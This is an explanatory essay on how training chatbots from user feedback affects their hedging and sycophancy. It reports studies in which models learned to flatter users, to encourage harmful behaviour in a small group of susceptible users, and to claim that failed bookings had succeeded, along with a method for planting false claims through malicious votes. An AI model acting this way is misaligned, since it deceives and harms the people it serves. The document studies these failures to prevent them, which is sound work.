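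A model can gain from dropping its hedges even if it doesn't claim certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries and showed them only the opening words of an AI's answer. The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it nearly 90 percent of the time when it began with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and looked it up about 90 percent of the time when it began with one such as "I'm not sure, maybe". They relied on answers with plain openings, such as "the answer is", about as often as on those with confident ones.

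When the AI hedged only on its wrong answers and participants learned the result each time, they learned to use the hedges, relying on almost all of its confident answers and almost none of its hedged ones. Another group, which saw five confident errors in the first 20 rounds, made the right choice only 86 percent of the time even after the AI's wording became accurate, compared with 98 percent for a group that had seen five unnecessary hedges. Confident errors therefore do lasting harm to people's judgement, but a verdict given straight after an answer is too early to reflect that harm.

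The penalty for hedging may also depend on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. The models also hedged more in Japanese. When GPT-4o was prompted to express its certainty, 59 percent of its expressions were weak in Japanese, compared with about 4 percent in English. A developer who pools verdicts from several languages may therefore be averaging quite different penalties for the same hedge.

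None of the participants in these studies were ordinary users pressing a button to judge an answer to their own question, and several of the studies measured reliance or agreement instead of asking for a verdict. These studies are still more relevant to a "correct" button than studies of which answer people like better.

### What people prefer when they know the truth

People can prefer a confident answer even when they know it is false. For *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed people pairs of ChatGPT responses and asked which they preferred. In one experiment, both responses had the same text, but one marked true statements in bold and crossed out false ones. Participants chose the unmarked version in 223 of 370 cases (60 percent). In another, the question concerned an event too recent for ChatGPT to know about. One response said so, the other gave false information,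 and the instructions explained the difference. Participants chose the false response in 247 of 355 cases (70 percent).

The researchers then repeated both experiments with new participants, who had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen response was true and wait 30 seconds if they were wrong. The preference for unmarked text almost disappeared, falling to 51 percent, but 68 percent still chose the falsehood over the admission of ignorance.

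The instructions had already told participants the truth, so these choices were not judgements of correctness. Some participants thought the unmarked text looked neater. They also said that accuracy mattered more to them than confidence and that admitting ignorance made ChatGPT more trustworthy, which conflicted with their choices. Participants were asked which response they preferred, and asking "Is this correct?" might have produced a different result.

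People rating overall quality also dislike missing answers. In an experiment on 900 responses, Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating more than any other kind of error, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The responses were to writing tasks, so a refusal usually left the person with nothing usable, which is worse than getting "I don't know" in reply to an unanswerable question. In their experiment on wording, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality ratings, but a confident tone may not have caused the higher ratings, since better responses may also sound more assertive.

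The bias in existing training data looks smaller. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets of preference pairs for expressions of certainty and uncertainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of the rejected texts and 4.47 percent of the chosen ones, and expressions of strong certainty in 2.95 and 2.72 percent. Annotators therefore seem to have preferred plain statements to both hedges and emphatic confidence.

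### How reward models score hedges

A reward model can turn that small difference into a large penalty. Zhou and colleagues tested an existing reward model trained on these datasets, giving it questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The openings contained no actual answer, which made the test artificial but meant that only the wording could explain the differences in score.

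Newer reward models have the same bias when they score complete answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including one that led a widely used ranking. They argue that a reward model should score a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. They then added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some of the answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6 percent on average. When both answers were wrong and only one was hedged, all five preferred the plain one. Training with such a reward would discourage a model from hedging even when its answer is wrong.

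The researchers also found a partial repair that needs no new training data from users. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers subtracted the average list for plain answers from the average list for hedged answers, which gave a direction that corresponds to hedging. They then removed that direction from each new answer's list before the reward model scored the answer. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models, while their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1 percent. The repaired models still tended to prefer plain answers on questions they could judge correctly, and preferred hedged ones on questions they got wrong. The researchers did not train a language model with the repaired rewards, so the repair's effect on a language model's hedging is unknown.

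### Judging one answer or two

The penalty for hedging may also depend on whether the judge sees one answer or compares two. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026), the language model GPT-4o-mini judged short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and a Hindi-English mix. When it judged one answer at a time, it accepted 99.84 percent of assertive correct answers and 99.92 percent of hedged ones. When it compared two correct answers that differed only in wording, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and declared the other four ties.

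Correctness almost always outweighed tone, and the judge preferred a hedged correct answer to an assertive wrong one in 1,277 of 1,280 comparisons. In an early trial that judged answers one at a time, the judge accepted 60 percent of hedged answers and 95 percent of assertive ones, but most of that gap disappeared after the researchers replaced some unnatural Hindi wording.

Single verdicts probably protect hedged answers only when the judge can check them. A "correct" button on a single answer resembles the first kind of test, but the judge in that test had the right answer in front of it, so a hedge gave it no new information. A user who doesn't know the answer may reasonably treat a hedge as evidence that the answer is wrong. In the collaboration experiment, people judged one turn at a time and still accepted correct turns far less often when they came with a hedge.

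When two answers were both correct, the judge almost always preferred the one worded more assertively. If a developer who turns verdicts into preference pairs uses such a model to choose the best of several approved answers, its choices could remove the hedges from the training data without making the answers more accurate.

### Hedging before and after training

Comparisons of finished models suggest that training on preferences reduces hedging, but they can't isolate the cause. Zhou and colleagues asked models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families to express how certain they were. The versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of uncertainty, while the earlier versions did the opposite. The later Llama 2 version had also had supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of training. Hosking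 and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models whose responses received similar quality ratings. But there were many other differences in how these models were built.

Training can also increase hedging if the judge favours it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, before and after DPO on pairs that a language model had labelled. Across three tests of whether the model described things that weren't there, its use of four hedges ("appears to be", "possibly", "seems to be" and "suggests") roughly doubled, from 1,497 to 3,045. The share of responses with at least one hedge also rose. The researchers attribute the change to the judge's preferences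 in wording. A judge that looks for false descriptions could have a similar effect, because "this appears to be a dog" is harder to fault than "this is a dog".

There seems to be no published experiment that measures hedging in the same way before and after training on end users' correctness verdicts. The closest is by Gao, Chen and colleagues, but their system could only select an answer or abstain, so it could not hedge.

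## How user reactions pushed deployed assistants toward agreement and flattery

Users often reveal what they believe before the model answers. A model trained on their verdicts can therefore win approval by repeating their beliefs, whether or not they are true. OpenAI and Meta have both reported that when they trained deployed chatbots on users' reactions, the chatbots became more pleasing in ways the companies had not wanted.

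### How a user's beliefs distort verdicts

Suppose a user writes, "Kalai finished his dissertation in 2002, didn't he?" The correct year is 2001, but the user sincerely believes it was 2002, so they will probably press "correct" if the chatbot agrees and "wrong" if it gives the right year.

In a hypothetical example, 100 users each suggest a year. Eighty suggest 2001, which is right, and 20 suggest 2002. They approve 95 percent of answers that match their belief and 30 percent of answers that contradict it.

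| What the model does | Correct answers | Approved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 2001 | 100% | 82% |
| Always says 2002 | 0% | 43% |
| Agrees with each user | 80% | 95% |

The model earns the most approval by agreeing with everyone, even though the verdicts look informative, with a true approval rate (t) of 0.82 and a false approval rate (f) of 0.43 from the first two rows. When most users share a misconception, training teaches the model to repeat it to everybody. Here only a minority is mistaken, and the model learns to mislead them because their prompts identify them. It may still answer 2001 when a user doesn't suggest a year, in which case an ordinary accuracy test would not detect the problem.

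### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI describes this signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

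OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and so probably amplified the shift. Memory of past conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't compare the same update with and without the reward based on thumbs ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

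Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an existing one, even if the existing one doesn't change. Suppose the primary reward is 0.8 for an honest correction and 0.6 for a flattering reply, while the thumbs reward is 0.5 for the correction and 0.9 for the flattering reply. If the developer takes a weighted average of the two, the flattering reply scores higher once the thumbs reward has more than a third of the total weight.

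OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. It ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing the results with the old model's, and people seemed to like the new one. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the test had the same weakness as the training, which also used those clicks. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and no test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

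By Sunday, two days after the release, early usage and feedback had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some models early. Problems with personality, reliability or deception can now block a release even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback.

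### What more hearts cost at Meta

Meta's study of heart reactions, which the company calls Love reactions, provides the measurements that OpenAI's account lacks. Han and colleagues combined a reward model for hearts with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They preferred hearts to thumbs-up because hearts were more closely associated with users returning. A rise of 10 percentage points in a new user's rate of hearts was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up.

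A heart shows that someone liked a response, but not that they judged it correct. The team set the weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, varied the weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
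| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase was small in absolute terms, raising the share of responses that received a heart from 0.1 to 0.128 percent. For every 100,000 responses, the most heavily trained version received about 28 more hearts and wrote about 2,080 more responses containing "bye". Both trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and their tone became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

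The reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals because users seldom respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to offset the penalty, much as OpenAI had relied on its primary reward. To address the goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high. The study is evidence that rewarding hearts makes a chatbot ingratiating, but it does not show whether the chatbot also becomes less truthful, because the team did not measure how often it agreed with false beliefs.

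### How strongly people favour agreement

Researchers had found signs of this bias in human judgements before either episode. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to describe how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether they matched the user's beliefs, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

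Researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a convincing reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who does would probably be a worse judge.

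Optimising for that reward model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave increasingly biased feedback on work that users said they liked or disliked, and it more often repeated users' mistakes. But using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced some kinds of sycophancy. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

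Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to grade how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
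|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (Anthropic's data) | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Users of Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for responses that agree with valid claims. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose users favoured agreement most strongly when their moral claims were invalid. These users vote on answers to their own prompts, as people do when they press a feedback button. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a model trained on data full of valid claims could still learn that agreement is good in general.

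Sycophancy may also have sources other than user reactions. When the same team trained a small model with an automated judge, inappropriate agreement ended about 3 percentage points higher if the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness than if they played those values down. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, which fits OpenAI's suspicion about memory.

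People also rate agreement highly when they ask for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people talked with GPT-4o for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

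Participants who got the agreeing version rated the quality of its responses about 9 percent higher and their own likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. They also felt more strongly that they had been in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. Many described the agreeing AI as objective or fair, so they may have taken its agreement for good judgement.

These real conflicts had no known right answer. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and they still rated the agreeing response higher. None of the experiments included a neutral response, so we can't tell how much participants were rewarding agreement and how much they were punishing disapproval.

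### When training amplifies agreement

A modest bias in people's judgements can have a large effect on a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They consider prompts that express a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that don't. As in the earlier example of over-optimisation, training with a KL penalty of strength β makes each answer's probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training, m₁ the average of e^(reward/β) among agreeing answers, and m₀ its average among the rest. Then

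change in the share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀].

Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. If training is mild (a large β), this nearly always depends on whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. If training is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to make agreement more common. The table gives two invented cases in which the model agrees 20 percent of the time before training.

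| Rewards | Agreement after mild training (β = 0.2) | Agreement after strong training (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answers 0.7, corrections 0.6 | 29% | 65% |
| Agreeing answers 0.5, but one in 20 scores 0.9; corrections 0.6 | 17% | 84% |

In the second case, corrections have the higher average reward, so mild training makes the model less sycophantic. Strong training then makes it more sycophantic by favouring the rare agreeing answers that score 0.9. A developer who stopped testing after the mild training would expect further training to reduce sycophancy.

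In the theory, the difference in rewards comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. If the reward model fits people's choices exactly, agreeing answers get the higher average reward whenever the log-odds of people choosing them, averaged over all such pairs, is positive. People can therefore prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs while corrections get the higher average reward. For example, if people choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairs and 1 percent of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

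A similar calculation works for yes-or-no verdicts, because a reward model fitted to them scores each answer by its log-odds of approval. Among users who believed the answer was 2002, agreeing with them had a 95 percent chance of approval and correcting them had a 30 percent chance, which gives scores of 2.9 and −0.8. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, since people favour answers that match their own beliefs. Users always judge answers to their own prompts, but nobody seems to have tested the conjecture on their verdicts.

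To see how common the problem is, the researchers took questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an unjustified challenge. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

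The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = β · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀.

This keeps agreement at its starting rate while changing the result of training as little as possible. In the table's first case, the penalty is 0.1, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. In the second, the penalty is zero for mild training and about 0.15 for strong training.

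The correction doesn't remove sycophancy that was there before training. It also requires the developer to know which users are mistaken. A second program has to detect agreement, which can be subtle, and the model may learn to exploit that program's errors. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction itself, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when it was used to choose the best of several answers.

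### Learning which users to flatter

A model can also learn to flatter only the users who reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to repeatedly train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but failed, and the user couldn't see the error.

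Within a few rounds, the therapist was encouraging harmful behaviour and the booking assistant was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2 percent of users reward harmful encouragement. The background given for these users suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could do so because users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, whereas a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who judge it.

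This model scored no differently on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved those scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. That helped in some settings, but the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures and instead began talking people out of their trips, for instance by mentioning bad weather in New York.

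Language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that a model can learn to single out a small group of susceptible users if such a group exists, but they don't show how many real users would reward a chatbot for harming them.

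### When the user knows better

Giving way to a user is often right. If the chatbot answers 2002 and the librarian, now holding the library record, replies that it was 2001, the chatbot should change its answer. How readily it should do so depends on its initial confidence and on how much more often users object to wrong answers than to correct ones. Suppose users object to 60 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of correct ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection should reduce a model's confidence from 70 to 16 percent, but only from 99 to 89 percent. If users object to 20 percent of wrong answers and 15 percent of correct ones, an objection should reduce the model's confidence only from 70 to 64 percent.

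Rewarding approval doesn't teach a model to weigh objections in this way, because a user with the library record and a user with a faulty memory will both approve when the model gives in.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that researchers have overemphasized approval-seeking. They see yielding on facts as an excess of a useful behaviour, revising an answer in the light of new information. They gave four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, exam questions along with a claim that a wrong option was correct. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. They followed the user's claim about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would see it.

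The researchers then added questions that the models had got wrong and suggested the right answers. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78 percent of the time when it came from the user and 98 percent of the time when it came from a trustworthy source. For Opus 5, the figures were 21 and 27 percent. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but it also ignored many good corrections. Telling models not to be sycophantic made them less likely to adopt both wrong and right suggestions. In two small open models, disabling 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

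These results don't show that training on user reactions is harmless, because the researchers tested finished models and didn't vary the training. Rewarding approval could teach a model to give users' claims too much weight in general, and it would then do so even when the user isn't watching. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work by Atwell and colleagues, who found that models move further towards users' beliefs than rational inference would justify. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also found no consistent evidence that yielding on facts shares a mechanism with overpraising people's work or validating their moral views, so their explanation may not apply to the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

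Their results do give developers a reason not to penalise all agreement. In the dissertation example, 80 of the 100 users had the right year, and a model that learned to contradict users would serve them worse. A developer who tests only with mistaken users can't tell whether a model has become better at judging users' claims or just more likely to reject them, so the test also needs users who are right when the model is wrong.

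## Checking and weighting verdicts before training on them

A log of users' verdicts doesn't show whether each user looked the answer up or guessed. Developers can try to work out which users' verdicts to trust, or they can use the verdicts only to decide which answers to check.

### Weighting users by their reliability

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for combining unreliable judges in 1979. Applied to verdicts, it gives each user their own true approval rate (t) and false approval rate (f). If users judge an answer independently, then

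odds that the answer is correct = prior odds × t/f for each user who approved it × (1 − t)/(1 − f) for each user who rejected it.

The prior odds reflect how often the model is right overall. An approval from a user with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 9, while one from a user with t = 0.9 and f = 0.6 multiplies them by only 1.5.

With enough questions whose answers are known, the developer can measure each user's rates directly and could also use them in the correction for known error rates. Otherwise, the method estimates the rates from how users agree with one another:

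1. Estimate the probability that each answer is correct, starting from the majority vote.
2. Compare each user's verdicts with those probabilities to estimate their t and f.
3. Recalculate the probabilities with the new rates, and repeat until the numbers settle.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge the same 1,000 answers, half of them correct. Ana judges 90 percent of answers accurately (t = 0.9, f = 0.1), and Ben and Carla each judge 70 percent accurately (t = 0.7, f = 0.3). The developer sees only their votes. If their mistakes are independent, the votes should split like this:

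| Votes | Number of answers | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 450 | 98% |
| Ana and Ben against Carla | 210 | 90% |
| Ana and Carla against Ben | 210 | 90% |
| Ben and Carla against Ana | 130 | 38% |

Ana agrees with the majority 87 percent of the time, and Ben and Carla each agree with it 79 percent of the time. These rates are the first estimates of their accuracy, so Ana's votes count for more in the next round. Further rounds bring the estimates to 90 percent for Ana and 70 percent each for Ben and Carla, and Ana's vote then outweighs the other two combined. The weighted verdicts are correct for 90 percent of the answers, compared with 86.8 percent for the majority vote.

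The method fails if users make the same errors. Suppose Ben and Carla rely on the same faulty website and always give the same verdict, which is still right 70 percent of the time. They form the majority on every answer, so the first round rates them as perfect and Ana as 66 percent accurate, and further rounds don't change these ratings. The weighted verdicts are right 70 percent of the time, much less often than Ana alone. Testing the users on questions with known answers would reveal the mistake.

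The method also needs several users to judge the same answer, but chatbot users mostly see new answers to their own questions. The developer then has only an approval rate for each user. A rate of 81 percent could come from someone who approves 90 percent of correct answers and 60 percent of wrong ones (t = 0.9, f = 0.6) and saw 70 percent correct answers, or from someone who approves 81 percent of answers whether or not they are correct. Checking some of the answers each user rated would distinguish the two, but it takes many checks. If f is 0.6, an estimate based on 20 wrong answers has a standard error of 0.11, and few users rate enough answers to include 20 wrong ones.

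### Asking people to predict one another's answers

*Peer prediction* scores people's answers by comparing them with other people's, and is designed to reward honesty even when nobody can check the truth. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes two versions. In the first (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), the organiser uses each person's answer to predict someone else's, and scores the person on how good the prediction is. To do this, the organiser must know what people believed beforehand. The second, *Bayesian truth serum* (Prelec, 2004), avoids this requirement by also asking each person to predict how everyone else will answer.

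Let x_k be the share of people who give answer k, m_k the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y_k one person's own prediction. Someone who gives answer k scores

log(x_k / m_k) + Σ x_j · log(y_j / x_j), summed over all possible answers j.

The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions and reaches its maximum, zero, when a person's predictions match the actual shares.

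Suppose 60 percent of people say it is true that we use only ten percent of our brains, 40 percent say it is false, and everyone predicted that 75 percent would say "true" and 25 percent "false". "True" is less common than predicted, so its first term is log(0.6/0.75), or −0.22. "False" is more common than predicted, so its first term is log(0.4/0.25), or 0.47. The second term is −0.05 for everyone. The people who correctly said "false" therefore score higher, although majority voting would have chosen "true".

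This works only if people's predictions reflect how popular the myth is. If everyone had predicted an even split, "true" would have scored higher. The serum is designed to reward people for reporting their beliefs honestly, even if those beliefs are wrong. To apply it to verdicts, a developer would also have to show the same answer to several users, ask them what share of other users would approve it, and give them some reason to care about their score.

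Mytsyk and colleagues avoided these practical problems by scoring a model's own answers instead of users' verdicts. They trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 800 true-or-false questions that each included the user's opinion. The model answered each question 64 times, each time also predicting what percentage of people would answer "true". The truth serum scored each response against the other responses to the same question, and GRPO used the score as the reward. Training did not use an answer key.

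The researchers then asked 100 new questions with and without the user's opinion. Adding the opinion changed 23 percent of the answers before training and 4 percent afterwards. Accuracy rose from 80 to 93 percent with the opinion present and fell by 2 percentage points without it. Fine-tuning on examples with known answers worked slightly better. Only 1 percent of answers then changed, and the method used about one-eightieth of the computing power. The truth serum is therefore mainly of interest where correct answers are scarce.

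Mytsyk and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions and with a large enough group, repeating the user's opinion earns a lower average reward than reporting what the model believes. They did not prove that training would remove sycophancy. They also point out that the reward would preserve an error the model already believed. If all 64 responses confidently give the same wrong answer, they all score zero and the model learns nothing.

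On the same test, the share of changed answers rose by 1 to 3 points for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and fell by 9 points for Phi-3. However, the researchers had to select that version of Phi-3 by hand, using the correct answers, because further training made the model give the same answer with and without the opinion. They ran each experiment only once. Rewarding predictions alone reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full score, which the theory does not explain.

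### Votes meant to mislead

Some users may give false verdicts on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user could plant false claims in a model trained on feedback, using only prompts and votes. They simulated the votes and used KTO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, 200 of them malicious. In multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the planted claim up to 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent before training. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack.

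Adding honest votes gave little protection, because the effect depended mainly on the number of malicious examples rather than their share of the data. When the researchers mixed 100 malicious examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without any malicious examples.

Planting a fact in open-ended answers was much harder. With up to 2,000 malicious examples out of 5,000, the model still gave its original answers. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were malicious, it gave the planted answer 16 percent of the time. The effect was also much weaker with DPO, at about 11 percent in multiple-choice questions and 5 percent in open-ended ones. These experiments show that votes can change what a model states as fact, but Hillel and colleagues did not test a defence or show how easily someone could do this to a large commercial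 chatbot.

Meta researchers had tested ways to filter out malicious users three years earlier. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied users who label text as safe or unsafe, some of whom are "trolls" who mislabel it. Their best method for most kinds of troll doesn't need several users to label the same text, because a model's predictions take the place of other users' votes:

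1. Train a classifier on part of the data and have it predict the labels in the rest, rotating until every label has a prediction.
2. Remove all the data from users who disagree with the predictions too often.
3. Remove the remaining labels that disagree with the predictions, and train the final classifier on what is left.

The table shows the final classifier's error rate. In every row except the first, half the users were simulated trolls.

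| Users | No filter | Filter labels only | Filter users and labels | Remove all troll data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All helpful | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Trolls reverse 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Trolls often label at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Trolls submit only unsafe text and mark it safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped most when trolls reversed their labels, because one odd label might be an honest mistake but a long run of them probably isn't. Filtering backfired in the last row, where trolls submitted unsafe text that was hard to recognise. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such text, so the classifier had little basis for flagging their labels as wrong.

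An attacker who approves only false claims about an obscure subject is like the trolls in the last row. A filter that compares each user's votes with everyone else's can't detect the attacker if nobody else votes on that subject. Limiting the number of votes per account would make an attack take more work, but the attacker could open more accounts. Checking the claim itself would work even if every vote on it were malicious.

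### Using rejections to find errors

Developers can use a verdict as a reason to check an answer instead of as a reward:

1. Collect the answers that users rejected or disputed.
2. Have an expert, a search of reliable sources or an automatic test establish whether each answer was right.
3. Train on the result. A confirmed error can supply a corrected answer, and an answer that was right after all can earn a positive reward.

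If the model says that Kalai finished his dissertation in 2001 and a user insists on 2002, the checker finds 2001 in the library record and the model keeps its answer. Training directly on the user's verdict would have penalised that answer. If the checker can't settle the question, the developer can leave the verdict out of training, as Kongsilp's reaction reader did with unclear replies.

Checking the answers that users reject is more efficient than checking answers at random, even when users are poor judges. In the earlier example of 100 answers, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.6, users rejected 19 answers, of which 12 were wrong, whereas 19 answers chosen at random would include about six wrong ones. The checker still has to recognise the errors. The experts in *EduPanel* missed more than half the planted errors, so a developer would need better evidence than an expert's first impression.

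OpenAI tests its models on conversations that users have flagged for factual errors. In March 2026, it reported that on such prompts, GPT-5.4's claims were 33 percent less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses were 18 percent less likely to contain any error. In May, it reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on especially challenging flagged conversations.

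The two measures can diverge. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often, because it tended to make more claims per response. If errors are independent, a response with eight claims that are each 5 percent likely to be wrong has a 34 percent chance of containing an error, and so does a response with ten claims that are each 4 percent likely to be wrong.

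OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a measure of whether the new model repeats the error the user flagged. It reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat that error and made substantially fewer factual errors overall. It also warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra a rate of 4.2 percent on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2 percent for Sol. This probably isn't the error rate on flagged conversations, because the post lists the benchmark under alignment and the ratio fits its separate claim that Astra is three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Astra's figure briefly changed to 2 percent around the launch before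 returning to 4.2. Two Stanford researchers told her that the system card gave "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of questions.

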